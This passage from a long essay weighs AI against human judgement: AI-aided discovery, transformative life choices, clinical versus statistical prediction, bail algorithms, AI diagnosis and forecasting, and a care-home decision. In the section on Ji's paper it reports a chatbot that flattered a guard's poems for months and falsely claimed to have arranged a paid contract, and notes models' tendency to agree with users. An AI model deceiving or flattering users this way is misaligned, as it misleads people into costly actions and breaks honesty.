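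The example is a weaker objection to AI than it looks. Copernicus had published the same view in 1543 and Kepler had developed it, so the model's training data would have included arguments on both sides. Most scholars of the time also rejected the view, so a model that did the same would have been no worse at astronomy than they were. A fair comparison would give the model a telescope too.

Felipe Csaszar, who studies strategy, replies that people also learn only from past experience. He expects AI to produce new ideas by searching enormous numbers of combinations, having several programs criticise one another's plans, and running simulations and experiments. He cites a study in which experienced investors rated a language model's business plans above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. However, investors' ratings are poor evidence here, since investors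 also dismissed Airbnb. Csaszar himself says that AI will learn strategy only if researchers find ways to measure whether a strategy is good.

Rosco Hunter's earlier reply, *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024), appeared on a personal website. Hunter told a language model to act as a creative scientist, and it defended the idea that a table might be conscious. This shows that a model can state a belief that goes beyond the evidence, but that is easy to do. Hunter makes a better point when he argues that an experiment is a series of actions, so a model that can learn which word should come next might also learn which action should. He agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model that cannot act on its surroundings cannot discover anything new about them.

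AI systems now act in this way. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) describes two, AUTOCOG and Auto-Psych, that design psychology experiments, recruit participants online, and use the results to plan the next experiment, with little human help. The article in Communications of the ACM had said that such steps "cannot be automated". So far, though, the two systems have worked on established subjects, such as what makes a series of coin tosses look random, where they recovered and improved on existing theories. Li and colleagues also point out that nobody has compared these projects with the same projects led by people.

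A case from biology shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an AI discovery. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but take tails from various viruses, which lets them enter new hosts. In 2025, before the team had published this finding, Penadés asked Google's "AI co-scientist", a group of programs built on a language model, how the pieces spread. Within two days, it gave the right answer as its top hypothesis.

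New Scientist then reported that the team's own 2023 paper, which the system had used, already described related pieces of DNA that take tails from viruses. Penadés said that the parts of the answer had been in print but that the system had put them together. Putting known facts together in a new way is a large part of forming a theory, and the Wrights also began with other people's records and observations of birds. Felin and Holweg could still object that the system recombined past data, but the stronger objection is that people chose the question and did the experiments. The case is good evidence that an AI system can propose a true theory before anyone has published it, but it gives no evidence that the system would have chosen to study the subject.

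To compare scholars with language models directly, Li and colleagues asked 73 scholars and 25 models to predict which features of an academic paper are associated with a discussion of racial or gender inequality, and to offer a theory of why. They scored the predictions against a statistical analysis of a large set of papers, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give.

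| Prediction task | Average person | Average model | People's answers combined | Models' answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

The average model equalled or beat the average person on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, pairs of features for gender, both groups did little better than chance. On single features, people gained more than the models from combining their answers, because they differed more from each other and their mistakes partly cancelled out. This gives some support to Felin and Holweg's view that disagreement is valuable. The models also revised their theories more readily when the results came in, while people were more selective.

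The study is a limited test of forward-looking thought. The papers already existed, so the models may have read many of them in training, and the task was to predict correlations rather than to make something new happen. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that only people form theories. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that critics who only point out how AI differs from human thought may underestimate what it can do, and finds Felin and Holweg unclear about how the two are related.

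In a footnote, Felin and Holweg connect their view with embodiment. They say it is central to their argument that people are biological organisms, and they cite work on relevance by Jaeger and colleagues. The flight case doesn't need that premise. Someone had to put wings in a wind tunnel and measure the lift, but a laboratory robot could do that too. The premise matters only if a system needs a living body to recognize that flight is worth attempting or that a wind tunnel would help.

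### Big decisions

Some choices have no fixed answer because they change the person who will judge them. The Wrights' choice of wing design was different, since the weight the wings could lift did not depend on what the brothers later came to value. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. She thought the theory likewise fits only middle-sized decisions.

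Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates a small decision with a shopper in front of identical boxes of corn flakes. She has no reason to prefer one, so deliberating would be silly, and she simply picks. Big decisions transform the person who makes them. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, the psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger gives examples such as moving to another country, changing career, becoming a parent and reporting a sexual assault.

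Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways a person can enter a new life. In *opting*, she knowingly makes a choice that will transform her and that she can't undo, and she remains aware of the life she rejected. In *converting*, a new outlook takes hold of her. In *drifting*, she takes a series of small steps without ever facing the large choice they add up to. A violinist might opt to give up the stage for teaching after months of thought. She might also drift into teaching by taking a few pupils while her hand recovers, then a few more, until she notices that she hasn't performed for three years. A record of musicians' careers would show the same change of job in both cases.

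### Transformative experience and expected utility

L. A. Paul developed the difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, as the first taste of an unfamiliar fruit does. It is personally transformative if it changes her values or her sense of who she is. Having a first child may be transformative in both ways, and each kind of transformation causes a separate problem for the expected-utility rule.

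If she can't know what being a parent will be like for her, she has no utility to put into the calculation. And if parenthood will change her values, she has to decide which values to use. Oxford University Press uses the example of adoption, asking whether the values that count are those she has at the start of the process, those of the person she may become, or some compromise. Suppose that both sets of values can go on one scale:

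| | Value to her now | Value to the person she would become |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Do not adopt | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If she gives her present values a weight of w and her future values a weight of 1 − w, adopting scores 0.9 − 0.5w and not adopting scores 0.8 − 0.2w. Adopting is better only if w is less than one third. With equal weights, adopting scores 0.65 and not adopting scores 0.70, so she should not adopt. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defended a weighted compromise of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). But she cannot learn what w should be from a survey of parents. It is also doubtful that her present and future values can be measured on a common scale, since one person's utilities before and after a transformation may be no more comparable than two people's.

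Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman (2015), reply that she can rely on testimony. She need not know what parenthood is like if people who know can tell her how good it is. Suppose that, of adoptive parents in circumstances like hers, 80% rate their lives at 0.9 and 20% at 0.3. She can treat her own future utility as another uncertain quantity and expect 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. This seems a good answer to Paul's first problem. It depends on data, which exist in this case because millions of people have already become parents, although she must still judge which of them are like her.

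Testimony helps much less with the second problem. The parents who give the ratings have already changed, and some may love their lives partly because they now have a parent's values. Someone who doesn't want those values can believe what the parents say and still decide not to have a child.

Paul suggests that a person can choose for the sake of discovery. Someone considering parenthood can ask whether they want to find out what it is like and who they would become, and they can answer that now. This works for people who find the unknown attractive. It would not help the violinist decide about her operation, because she does not want to discover what it is like to lose control of her fingers. It also gives no guidance to someone who is curious about both lives.

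McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people already have preferences when they face a decision. If people often construct their preferences while choosing, Paul's problem is less unusual than it seems, because many ordinary decisions also lack the settled ratings that decision theory requires.

None of this relies on a 4E view of the mind. Paul's second problem would arise for any agent whose choices can change its values, including a computer program that will keep learning. Embodiment can strengthen the first problem. If what an experience is like depends on having a particular body in a particular condition, descriptions will always leave something out. But a person can learn from testimony that a life is good without learning what it is like, so embodiment does not restore the argument against prediction.

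### Ji's illusion of opting

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Eugene Yu Ji (2026) argues that AI guidance can make such choices look more certain than they are. A ranking or a probability may make a way of life look like the safest or most suitable before the person has worked out what living it would mean. The person accepts the advice and feels that she has chosen, while in Ullmann-Margalit's terms she has drifted or converted. Ji thinks that this weakens the person's "meta-capacity" to form, test and revise ideas about her future, an ability that depends on other people and institutions.

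Ji describes "converting" as coercion, which is questionable because Ullmann-Margalit's German summary *Opting*, from the mid-1980s, translates the term as *Bekehrung*, the word for religious conversion. A convert may feel overwhelmed without anyone having forced her. The distinction matters because an adviser who coerces a person has wronged her, whereas one who inspires a conversion may not have.

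Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his free time. A chatbot praised them for months, claimed to have negotiated an advance of 100,000 yuan, and named a place to sign the contract, but nobody came. The guard printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Ji's second example is a student who takes up computer science because AI makes it look valuable, but AI then takes over much of the work beginners used to do.

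Ji's paper contains no original study, and neither example establishes its main claim. The chatbot gave the guard false information about a contract, and accurate information would have spared him the journey. The student's choice turned out badly because the labour market changed, and a teacher's advice might have led to the same choice. Ji needs a case in which accurate AI advice leaves someone less able to direct their own life. He cites research showing that people rely too much on automated recommendations and that language models' answers tend to agree with their users' views, which makes the danger plausible. A better test would randomly assign some students to an AI careers adviser and others to a human one, then compare how many alternatives each group considered and how readily they changed their plans a year later.

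One of his three proposals, *existential honesty*, requires an AI system to say what it cannot know and which values its advice assumes. If an adviser tells the violinist that 85% of musicians who moved into teaching are satisfied, it should add that these people are judging by the values they have now. This requirement follows from Paul's argument, so it does not depend on evidence that the illusion is common.

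*Ecological rationality*, which Ji adapts from Gigerenzer's work on matching rules of thumb to environments, requires guidance to suit the conditions in which people live. The same career advice may be one opinion among many for a student with well-connected parents and the only guidance available to a student without them. Here Ji does draw on the embedded thesis, because he holds that a person's ability to choose depends on the people and institutions around her. He needs only the modest version of that thesis, which few opponents of 4E cognition would deny.

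*Counterfactual reparation* requires companies and institutions to keep records of the assumptions behind their advice, and to help people return to paths that bad guidance led them to abandon. Keeping records is practical, and an institution can offer a second chance at a training course. Compensation is harder, because knowing what the violinist lost by leaving the stage on an adviser's recommendation would require estimating how her career would have gone if she had stayed, and how much she would have valued it.

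## Where statistical prediction outperforms human judgement

Many consequential decisions, unlike the violinist's move into teaching, come up thousands of times in much the same form. Parole boards, universities and hospitals judge large numbers of similar cases and later learn the outcomes of many of them. Researchers can therefore give the same cases to a person and a formula and compare their predictions with what happened. In such comparisons, going back nearly a century, formulas have usually predicted at least as well as people. This record is the strongest evidence against giving human judgement a special role in decisions.

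### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published what may be the first comparison of statistical prediction with human judgement. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe how he took the records of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 facts about each, such as age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

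In clinical prediction, a person weighs the information in her head, whereas in statistical prediction a formula, table or program combines it and gives the same answer every time. Both methods can use the same information, which can include human impressions. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, the formula used psychiatrists' ratings of each patient's history and character. It correctly classified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff correctly classified 52%.

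In his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, if we count as a draw one study that Meehl originally scored as a win for the clinicians. The clinicians often had more information. In one study, counsellors predicted students' first-year college grades using test scores, school grades, personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

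*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared predictions by formula with predictions by clinicians, on subjects from throat infections to job turnover. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the two methods were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. A gap counted as clear if it was at least as large as the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference to the results.

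Clinicians matched the formula in almost half the studies, so these counts do not show that they predict badly. But a formula is usually cheaper than a meeting of experts, so there is often good reason to use it when the two are equally accurate.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that a linear model of a judge's predictions usually predicts outcomes more accurately than the judge does. To build the model, a researcher collects the judge's predictions about many cases and finds the weighted sum of the cues that best reproduces them. The model contains only the judge's own average policy, because the researcher fits it without using any information about how the cases turned out.

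The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes in five studies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
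| The same students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters had given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The usual explanation is that people weigh the same cues differently from case to case. An admissions tutor may care more about test scores in the morning than in the afternoon, or mark an applicant down because the one before was brilliant. Let J be her prediction, M the part that the model reproduces, and e the rest, so that J = M + e. If e has nothing to do with M or with the outcome Y, then

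corr(J, Y) = corr(M, Y) × sd(M) / sd(J)

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The leftover part e makes her predictions more spread out without making them more informative, so sd(M) / sd(J) is less than 1. If the model's correlation with the outcome is 0.50 and this ratio is 0.8, hers is only 0.40.

People's judgements can be inconsistent. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (2016) cite a study in which pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, and their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* finds that replacing a judge with a statistical model of her own judgements improves predictions under almost any realistic conditions, though only slightly.

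The columns for random and equal weights show that the judges' weights added little. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gave each cue a random weight but kept its direction, so higher test scores, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. On average, these models did about as well as the models of the judges, and models with equal weights did better than both.

People still had to choose the cues and decide whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy, and rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did.

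### The broken-leg case

The equation for the judge's correlation assumes that e, the part of her prediction that the model misses, is only noise. But e might also contain something she knows that the formula leaves out. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. If a researcher then learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, she should ignore the formula.

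Grove and Meehl accept that a formula's mistakes can sometimes be corrected, but doubt that clinicians can often do this. Clinicians and formulas are equally accurate when they agree, so if clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they are not. Clinicians tend to remember the times they corrected the formula's mistakes and forget the times they replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

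The argument does not show that every kind of disagreement is a mistake, as Grove and Meehl also recognise. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions:

| | Cases | Formula right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 800 | 560 | 560 |
| They disagree because the clinician knows a decisive fact | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| They disagree because she weighs the cues inconsistently | 160 | 110 | 50 |
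| Total | 1,000 | 680 | 640 |

The formula is more accurate overall, although the clinician is right in three quarters of the 40 cases where she knows something special. If she overrode the formula only in those cases, she would be right 560 + 30 + 110 = 700 times, more often than the formula alone. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest setting a high threshold for overriding a formula. A hip cast meets it because anyone can verify the cast and everyone knows what it prevents. A parole officer's feeling that a man has turned his life around is much harder to verify, and its implications for his behaviour are much less certain.

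Grove and Meehl knew of no study that tested how often such exceptions improve predictions. Researchers have since examined many real overrides, mostly in criminal justice, with discouraging results. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that staff in Ontario overrode a risk score in 15.4% of cases, nearly always to raise it, and that the adjusted risk levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, which covers 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States, reports that overrides did not improve prediction.

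Pooled results are worse still for people whose scores staff had overridden. In pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the original score ranked the reoffender as the higher risk about 67% of the time. After the override this fell to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found an exception among child-welfare workers, who were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. The workers could see information about the family for themselves, so a wrong score could look odd to them.

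### Conditions for reliable intuition

The fire commanders who recognised what to do without comparing options seem to be a counterexample. Gary Klein, who led that study, spent several years working out his disagreement with Kahneman, who was known for research on errors of judgement. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough to contain cues to what will happen, and the person has had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

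A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and a sick baby may show subtle signs of infection that an experienced nurse has seen many times. A stock picker has no such cues, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help predict it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them.

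A person may meet the conditions for skilled intuition in one part of her job but not another. A hand surgeon sees within weeks whether a wound has healed, but she may never learn whether the patient was still glad of the operation ten years later. Kahneman and Klein found that people often feel just as sure of unskilled intuitions as of skilled ones, so her confidence is not a good guide to which of her judgements are skilled.

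The two conditions also help explain Meehl's results. Many of the studies concerned outcomes that are hard to predict from any available cue, such as whether someone will reoffend. A formula can detect weak cues in a large set of records and apply them consistently, whereas a person struggles to do either. Kahneman and Klein add that formulas beat people when outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention sometimes lapses.

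### Bail and the selective-labels problem

Many times a day, judges decide whether a defendant who has been arrested should wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used machine learning to predict the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, training their algorithm on records of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under New York law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only this risk.

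Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to return to court. The researchers estimated that following the algorithm could have reduced failures to return by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures to return.

Estimates like these face the selective-labels problem, in which researchers learn the outcome only for people whom a judge released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases 60 of them, and 6 fail to return, so an algorithm trained on these cases estimates a risk of 10%. But she may have jailed the other 40 because of something she noticed in court. If 16 of them would have failed to return, releasing all 100 would lead to 22 failures instead of the predicted 10. The algorithm's designers could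 not detect this error from the data, which include no outcomes for the jailed defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Imagine that a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100:

| | Released | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
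| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge's releases without the ten that the algorithm ranks riskiest | 80 | 12 |

The strict judge and the algorithm each jail ten more people than the lenient judge, but the strict judge prevents four failures and the algorithm prevents six. Researchers know the outcomes for the algorithm's ten because the lenient judge released them, so this comparison requires no guesses about people in jail. However, it tests the algorithm only on defendants whom a judge has already screened. The largest estimates of the algorithm's benefits also rely on inferring what jailed defendants would have done if released.

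A judge may also have had aims that the outcome measure ignored. If she released a mother because her children had nobody else to look after them, and the mother failed to return to court, the measure would count the release as a mistake, even though the judge might have known the risk and thought it worth taking. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this problem too. They checked whether the algorithm's gains came with more violent crime or greater racial disparity, and found that it could improve on the judges without increasing either.

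In a later study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, and developed a method that allows for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer. So some judges do seem to notice relevant facts that the algorithm misses, the courtroom equivalent of a broken leg. A court could identify these judges only by checking their past decisions, since the other 90% presumably also thought they had good reasons to override the algorithm.

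### AI and human judgement since 2025

The formulas in Meehl's review needed somebody to choose a few cues and turn each case into numbers, but language models can read the case notes directly. In a 2025 extension of their 2024 study, Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Using only what staff had written when the patient arrived, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it about two thirds of the time. Two experienced doctors who read the same records did so about half the time.

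Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) made the doctor's task more realistic in one respect. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game that begins with a short description of the patient. The player chooses what to ask and which tests to order, and receives only the information she requests. Microsoft's system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors could not consult colleagues or search the internet, as they normally would with such rare diseases, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary practice. But the system did well without anyone listing the relevant facts for it.

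Forecasting is a stricter test because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and a forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. On the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench in October 2025, superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored about 0.08, and the best language model scored about 0.10.

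In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, people and AI systems answer the same questions about current events. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in summer 2025, and in September 2026 an AI system was reported to have won a seasonal cup for the first time. One win among hundreds of entrants may be partly luck, and it does not show that AI systems now forecast better than the best people in general, but it makes it hard to argue that forecasting world events requires a human.

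### Centaur and the prediction of choices

Statistical methods can also predict what people will choose. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including gambles, memory tests and games in which people learn which option pays best. They wrote each experiment out as text and trained a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to predict what each participant would do next. They called the resulting model Centaur.

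Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of its training. It predicted these participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average error was 0.44 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.56 for the specialised models. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about exp(−0.44) = 0.64 to the choice a person made, while the specialised models gave about 0.57. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

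Several psychologists dispute Binz and colleagues' claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) found that it recalled 256 digits in a memory test where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. On several of these tasks, Centaur's predictions were still close to what people had done under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in the answers than on an understanding of the task.

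Even a perfect predictor of choices might work differently from the people it predicts. A physicist can predict where a fielder using the gaze heuristic will end up by calculating where the ball will land, but the fielder makes no such calculation. Dawes made the same point about models of judges, using the term "paramorphic" for a formula that simulates a judge's predictions without describing how she makes them. Centaur's success is therefore weak evidence that people decide by computation.

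In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) argue from a review of 363 articles that human and artificial cognition work in comparable ways, because both rely on statistical patterns and share weaknesses such as bias and distorted memory. They are right that critics of AI often compare it with an idealised human reasoner. But similar errors can have different causes, and they accept that people and AI systems differ in embodiment.

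Centaur is still awkward for the stronger 4E views because it predicts a participant's choices fairly well from a written record, without access to her posture, heartbeat or tiredness. A 4E theorist can reply that the record already contains the effects of her body, and that most of the experiments required little bodily activity. That reply is fair, but it also means that anyone who only wants to predict choices of this kind can do so without measuring the body.

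Predicting a choice is also different from making it. Suppose the violinist saw a prediction from Centaur that there was a 90% chance she would decline the operation. She would learn something about herself, but she would still have to decide, and the prediction would not give her a reason to decline.

### What the comparisons fix in advance

The main 4E reply to this research is that somebody has already framed the problem before human and statistical predictions are compared. Grove and colleagues could include only studies with a stated outcome and a way to score each prediction. In the bail study, somebody had decided that there were two options and that returning to court was what mattered. Kahneman and Klein similarly note that an algorithm needs, among other things, an adequate set of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that will not change too soon.

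Dawes describes a dispute that shows how much this work can matter. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would be better at stopping an attacker, and civil-liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. Their answer was that it should stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders. The ballistics experts rated each bullet on these three aims, and a formula added up the ratings with equal weights. The bullet with the highest total stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

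The formula ended the dispute only after people had agreed on what they wanted. This supports the missing-inputs claim, and the reply is right about this. It also explains how people in studies in Meehl's tradition can rarely outperform a formula and still be indispensable to it, as the doctors who recorded the biopsy features were.

However, the reply gives no reason to prefer a person's prediction in the many decisions courts, banks and universities make where the options and aims are already settled. It also does little to defend the value of meeting someone face to face. The college counsellors had interviewed the students, which should have given them whatever a person can pick up from another's voice and manner, but their predictions were no more accurate than those based on two numbers. Enactivists who think such meetings reveal something important need to show that it improves prediction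 or explain what other purpose it serves.

The reply also applies to fewer cases than it once did. Microsoft's system chose its own questions and tests, so it partly worked out for itself what was relevant, although its designers had set the goal of diagnosing the disease. The emergency records support the 4E side better, because a nurse or doctor had already seen the patient and decided what to write down.

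*AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) argues that most objections to AI decisions about people rest on assumptions about human superiority rather than evidence about the quality of decisions. This is largely fair as a criticism of how people defend human prediction. Dawes complained in 1979 that his opponents kept saying better judges or longer-term outcomes would reverse the results, but had produced no examples in 25 years. But the quality of a decision also depends on what it was supposed to achieve. Even with a better prediction of each bullet's effects, the Denver council would still have had to decide how much risk to an attacker it should accept for the sake of a police officer's safety.

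## Which parts of a decision people should keep, and why

The Denver council chose what a bullet should achieve and left the arithmetic to a formula. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, proposed a similar but more general division in 1976. According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he separated deciding, a computation that can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgment and can draw on emotion. In Weizenbaum's terms, which use "decide" more narrowly than usual, a program can decide which care homes within ten miles have a free room, but only a person can choose whether her mother should live in one.

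According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), Weizenbaum objected to computers acting as judges or psychiatrists because they would reach decisions on grounds alien to human concerns, which he thought nobody should accept. He held this view even though he granted that their decisions might sometimes be correct and was willing to imagine a computer with a sense of itself.

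Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, answers that an outsider can be competent if she is well informed. A visiting doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who grew up there. Moor's example of a competent outsider was MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, although it had no bodily experience of infection. Moor is right that unfamiliar grounds for a decision need not be bad ones. But patients can sue a visiting doctor, and Moor accepts that they cannot sue a computer.

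In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a similar distinction between reckoning and judgment. He describes reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel, such as a chess program's, and judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought that suits the situation and is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He argues that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to judgment.

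Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that this standard is highly idealized and leaves unclear when people should use AI. A family discussing a care home late at night, tired and worried about money, may not meet Smith's standard either. If people often do a task without judgment in Smith's sense, a machine's lack of it is not enough to rule the machine out.

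Weizenbaum and Smith both distinguish kinds of thinking, but families and organisations hand over tasks, most of which involve some of each kind. Going through a single decision step by step makes it easier to see what they would give up.

### A care-home decision, step by step

Suppose Ruth is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice since the winter. Her daughter Anna wonders whether Ruth should move into a care home.

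| Step | What an AI system can contribute | What the 4E account says is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Detect falls, or changes in how much Ruth moves about | Concern for Ruth, which makes a change matter |
| Framing | Suggest other descriptions of the problem | A sense, from living with the situation, of what the problem is |
| Finding options | List alarms, home carers, sheltered flats and care homes | Trying things out in Ruth's house |
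| Predicting | Estimate the risk of another fall in each place | Knowledge of how she gets around her own kitchen |
| Valuing | Ask what she cares about and point out inconsistencies | Feelings and needs of its own |
| Committing | Complete the forms and book a room | Having to live with the choice |
| Revising | Track her weight, sleep and complaints after the move | Sensing, in her company, that she is unhappy |
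| Answering for the result | Keep a record of the reasons | A place among people who can blame or forgive it |

At some of these steps, what the machine lacks may not matter much. A motion sensor has no concern for Ruth, but it works all week, while Anna visits on Sundays, so the sensor may detect a change first. It helps to have both because Anna may notice things the sensor doesn't record, such as her mother no longer asking about the grandchildren.

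Framing influences the result more than its place near the top of the list suggests. Duke CE's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment* reports a 2026 study by the research organisation RAND that separates structuring a decision from choosing. An AI system that shapes the list of options can settle the outcome before anybody consciously chooses. That is a good reason to watch who does the framing, but people also frame decisions badly. If Anna asks which care home would be best, she has already assumed that her mother should move. A good adviser, human or artificial, would ask about Ruth's stair carpet and whether her sleeping pills make her unsteady.

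The 4E account is most useful here for what it adds to the prediction. Andy Clark, one of the philosophers who proposed the extended mind, wrote in 2003 about people with Alzheimer's disease in St Louis who did so badly on standard tests that they should not have been able to live alone. They managed because they had filled their homes with labels, photographs and message boards and kept important things in plain view. If Ruth copes in the same way, a test in a clinic will underestimate how well she manages at home, and a move will take away some of what she relies on. A program that predicts from clinic scores would miss this, but it could use an occupational therapist's record of watching her make lunch at home. The embedded thesis therefore identifies data that somebody should collect, but it does not show that data cannot help.

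At the committing step, an AI agent can already send the email that accepts the room, but this does little to settle who should decide to accept it. Moor distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one has the authority. If Ruth can still decide for herself, the authority to accept the room is hers, however good anyone else's judgment may be.

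Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis, in *Dancing with the algorithm*, use a shorter list: framing, evaluating, committing and enacting. They base it on interviews with 122 senior professionals in Italian organisations. They find AI most effective with data and information, and say that people's discretion matters most when a decision depends on context and ethics. Managers reported protecting that discretion, for example by overriding the system. Because these are the managers' own accounts, they are evidence of how managers see their role, but not of whether the overrides improved anything.

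### Whether people do it better

The third column of the table mixes several reasons for leaving a step to people. The most familiar is that people do it better. This is an empirical claim, as Moor insisted in 1979, and it must be rechecked for each task and each new system. It is already false for many predictions, and it will become false for more steps if AI keeps improving.

Even where the claim is true, it does not always justify having people keep a task. Moor thought it could be right to use a computer somewhat less competent than a person to spare people dangerous or very boring work. He also rejected the rule that people must always be able to override a computer. If computers drove more safely than people and accidents rose sharply whenever passengers took over, there would be a strong moral case for not letting passengers do so.

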